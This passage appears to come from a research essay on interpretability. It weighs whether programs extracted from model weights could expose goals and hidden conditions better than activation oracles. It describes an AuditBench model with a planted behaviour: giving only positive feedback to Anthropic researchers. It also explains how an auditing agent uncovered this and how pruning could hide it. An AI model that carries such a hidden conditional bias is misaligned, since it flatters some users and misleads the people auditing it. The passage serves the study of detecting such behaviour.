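The robot on the grid shows one reason the distance between goals is hard to measure. Suppose the distance between two goals is the share of squares from which they lead to different moves. While the charger is on c, "go to c" and "go to the charger" give the same move from all eight squares, so the distance is zero. If someone moves the charger to g, the two goals give different moves from every square, so the distance is 1. A useful measure would therefore have to specify which situations count, including ones that haven't happened yet. The maze experiments add a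 practical difficulty, since moving further along the cheese vector didn't make the agent pursue cheese more strongly.

Thurnherr's other suggestion, a decompiler that outputs the property of interest instead of a program, is closer to existing tools. Activation oracles do something similar, although they read activations rather than weights. He hoped this approach would need a smaller decompiler than his own, but an oracle is the same size as the model it reads. Karvonen and colleagues trained one for a 70-billion-parameter model in 90 GPU hours.

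But Thurnherr also wanted the reader to be a simple, narrow system that people could trust more than the model it examined. An oracle is as complex as that model and starts as a copy of it or of a closely related model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer may still report honestly when the original model would not, because its training rewards it for capturing as much of the activation as possible. This is plausible, but it gives a weaker guarantee than a derivation that someone can check.

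### What a program could add

The best argument for extracting programs is that the other methods reveal little about when a goal applies. In the maze, they show that the network responds to the cheese and the corner, but not how it chooses between them. A faithful program would have to contain the rule for that choice.

One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that look inside the model helped find this behaviour. Several used activations from 50 general prompts, which were unlikely to trigger it. In a program, the condition would be somewhere in the code even if no prompt had mentioned Anthropic.

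*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help a language model predict how another model would respond to a changed prompt. None of the three tools did better than reading the transcript. The output of natural language autoencoders contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the claims where the change affected the model's behaviour.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar weakness. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a mark beside one option, which was the right answer 30 times and then a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked whether a description of its activations could show if the mark had caused the error. Neither longer training nor a better design improved the results, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. This makes sense,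 because an activation comes from one run, while the weights determine what the model does in every run. A program extracted from the weights could in principle show what the model would have done without the mark.

### Why a program might add little

The first argument against programs is that their variables need meaningful names to be readable. The line that favours Anthropic researchers might read `if v812 > 0.3: v97 = 1`, and a reader would have to know that `v812` means "this user works at Anthropic". In a large model, that name would probably come from a labelled feature or a sentence, and any mistakes in those would carry over into the program. If the network uses many overlapping rules, as language models seem to do for arithmetic, the condition might not be on any single line.

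Experiments can also reveal conditions. The AuditBench agent used a tool that made the model write users' messages, and some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried users from different companies and discovered the favouritism. With this tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Testing a suspected condition takes a few prompts and doesn't require a program.

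A readable program would be most valuable for showing how a network behaves under conditions that nobody thinks to test. But D-RASP's pruning would probably remove the connections behind that behaviour, because it keeps only those that matter on a chosen set of inputs. If those inputs never include a user from Anthropic, for example, the connections behind the favouritism make no difference, so the program would leave them out.
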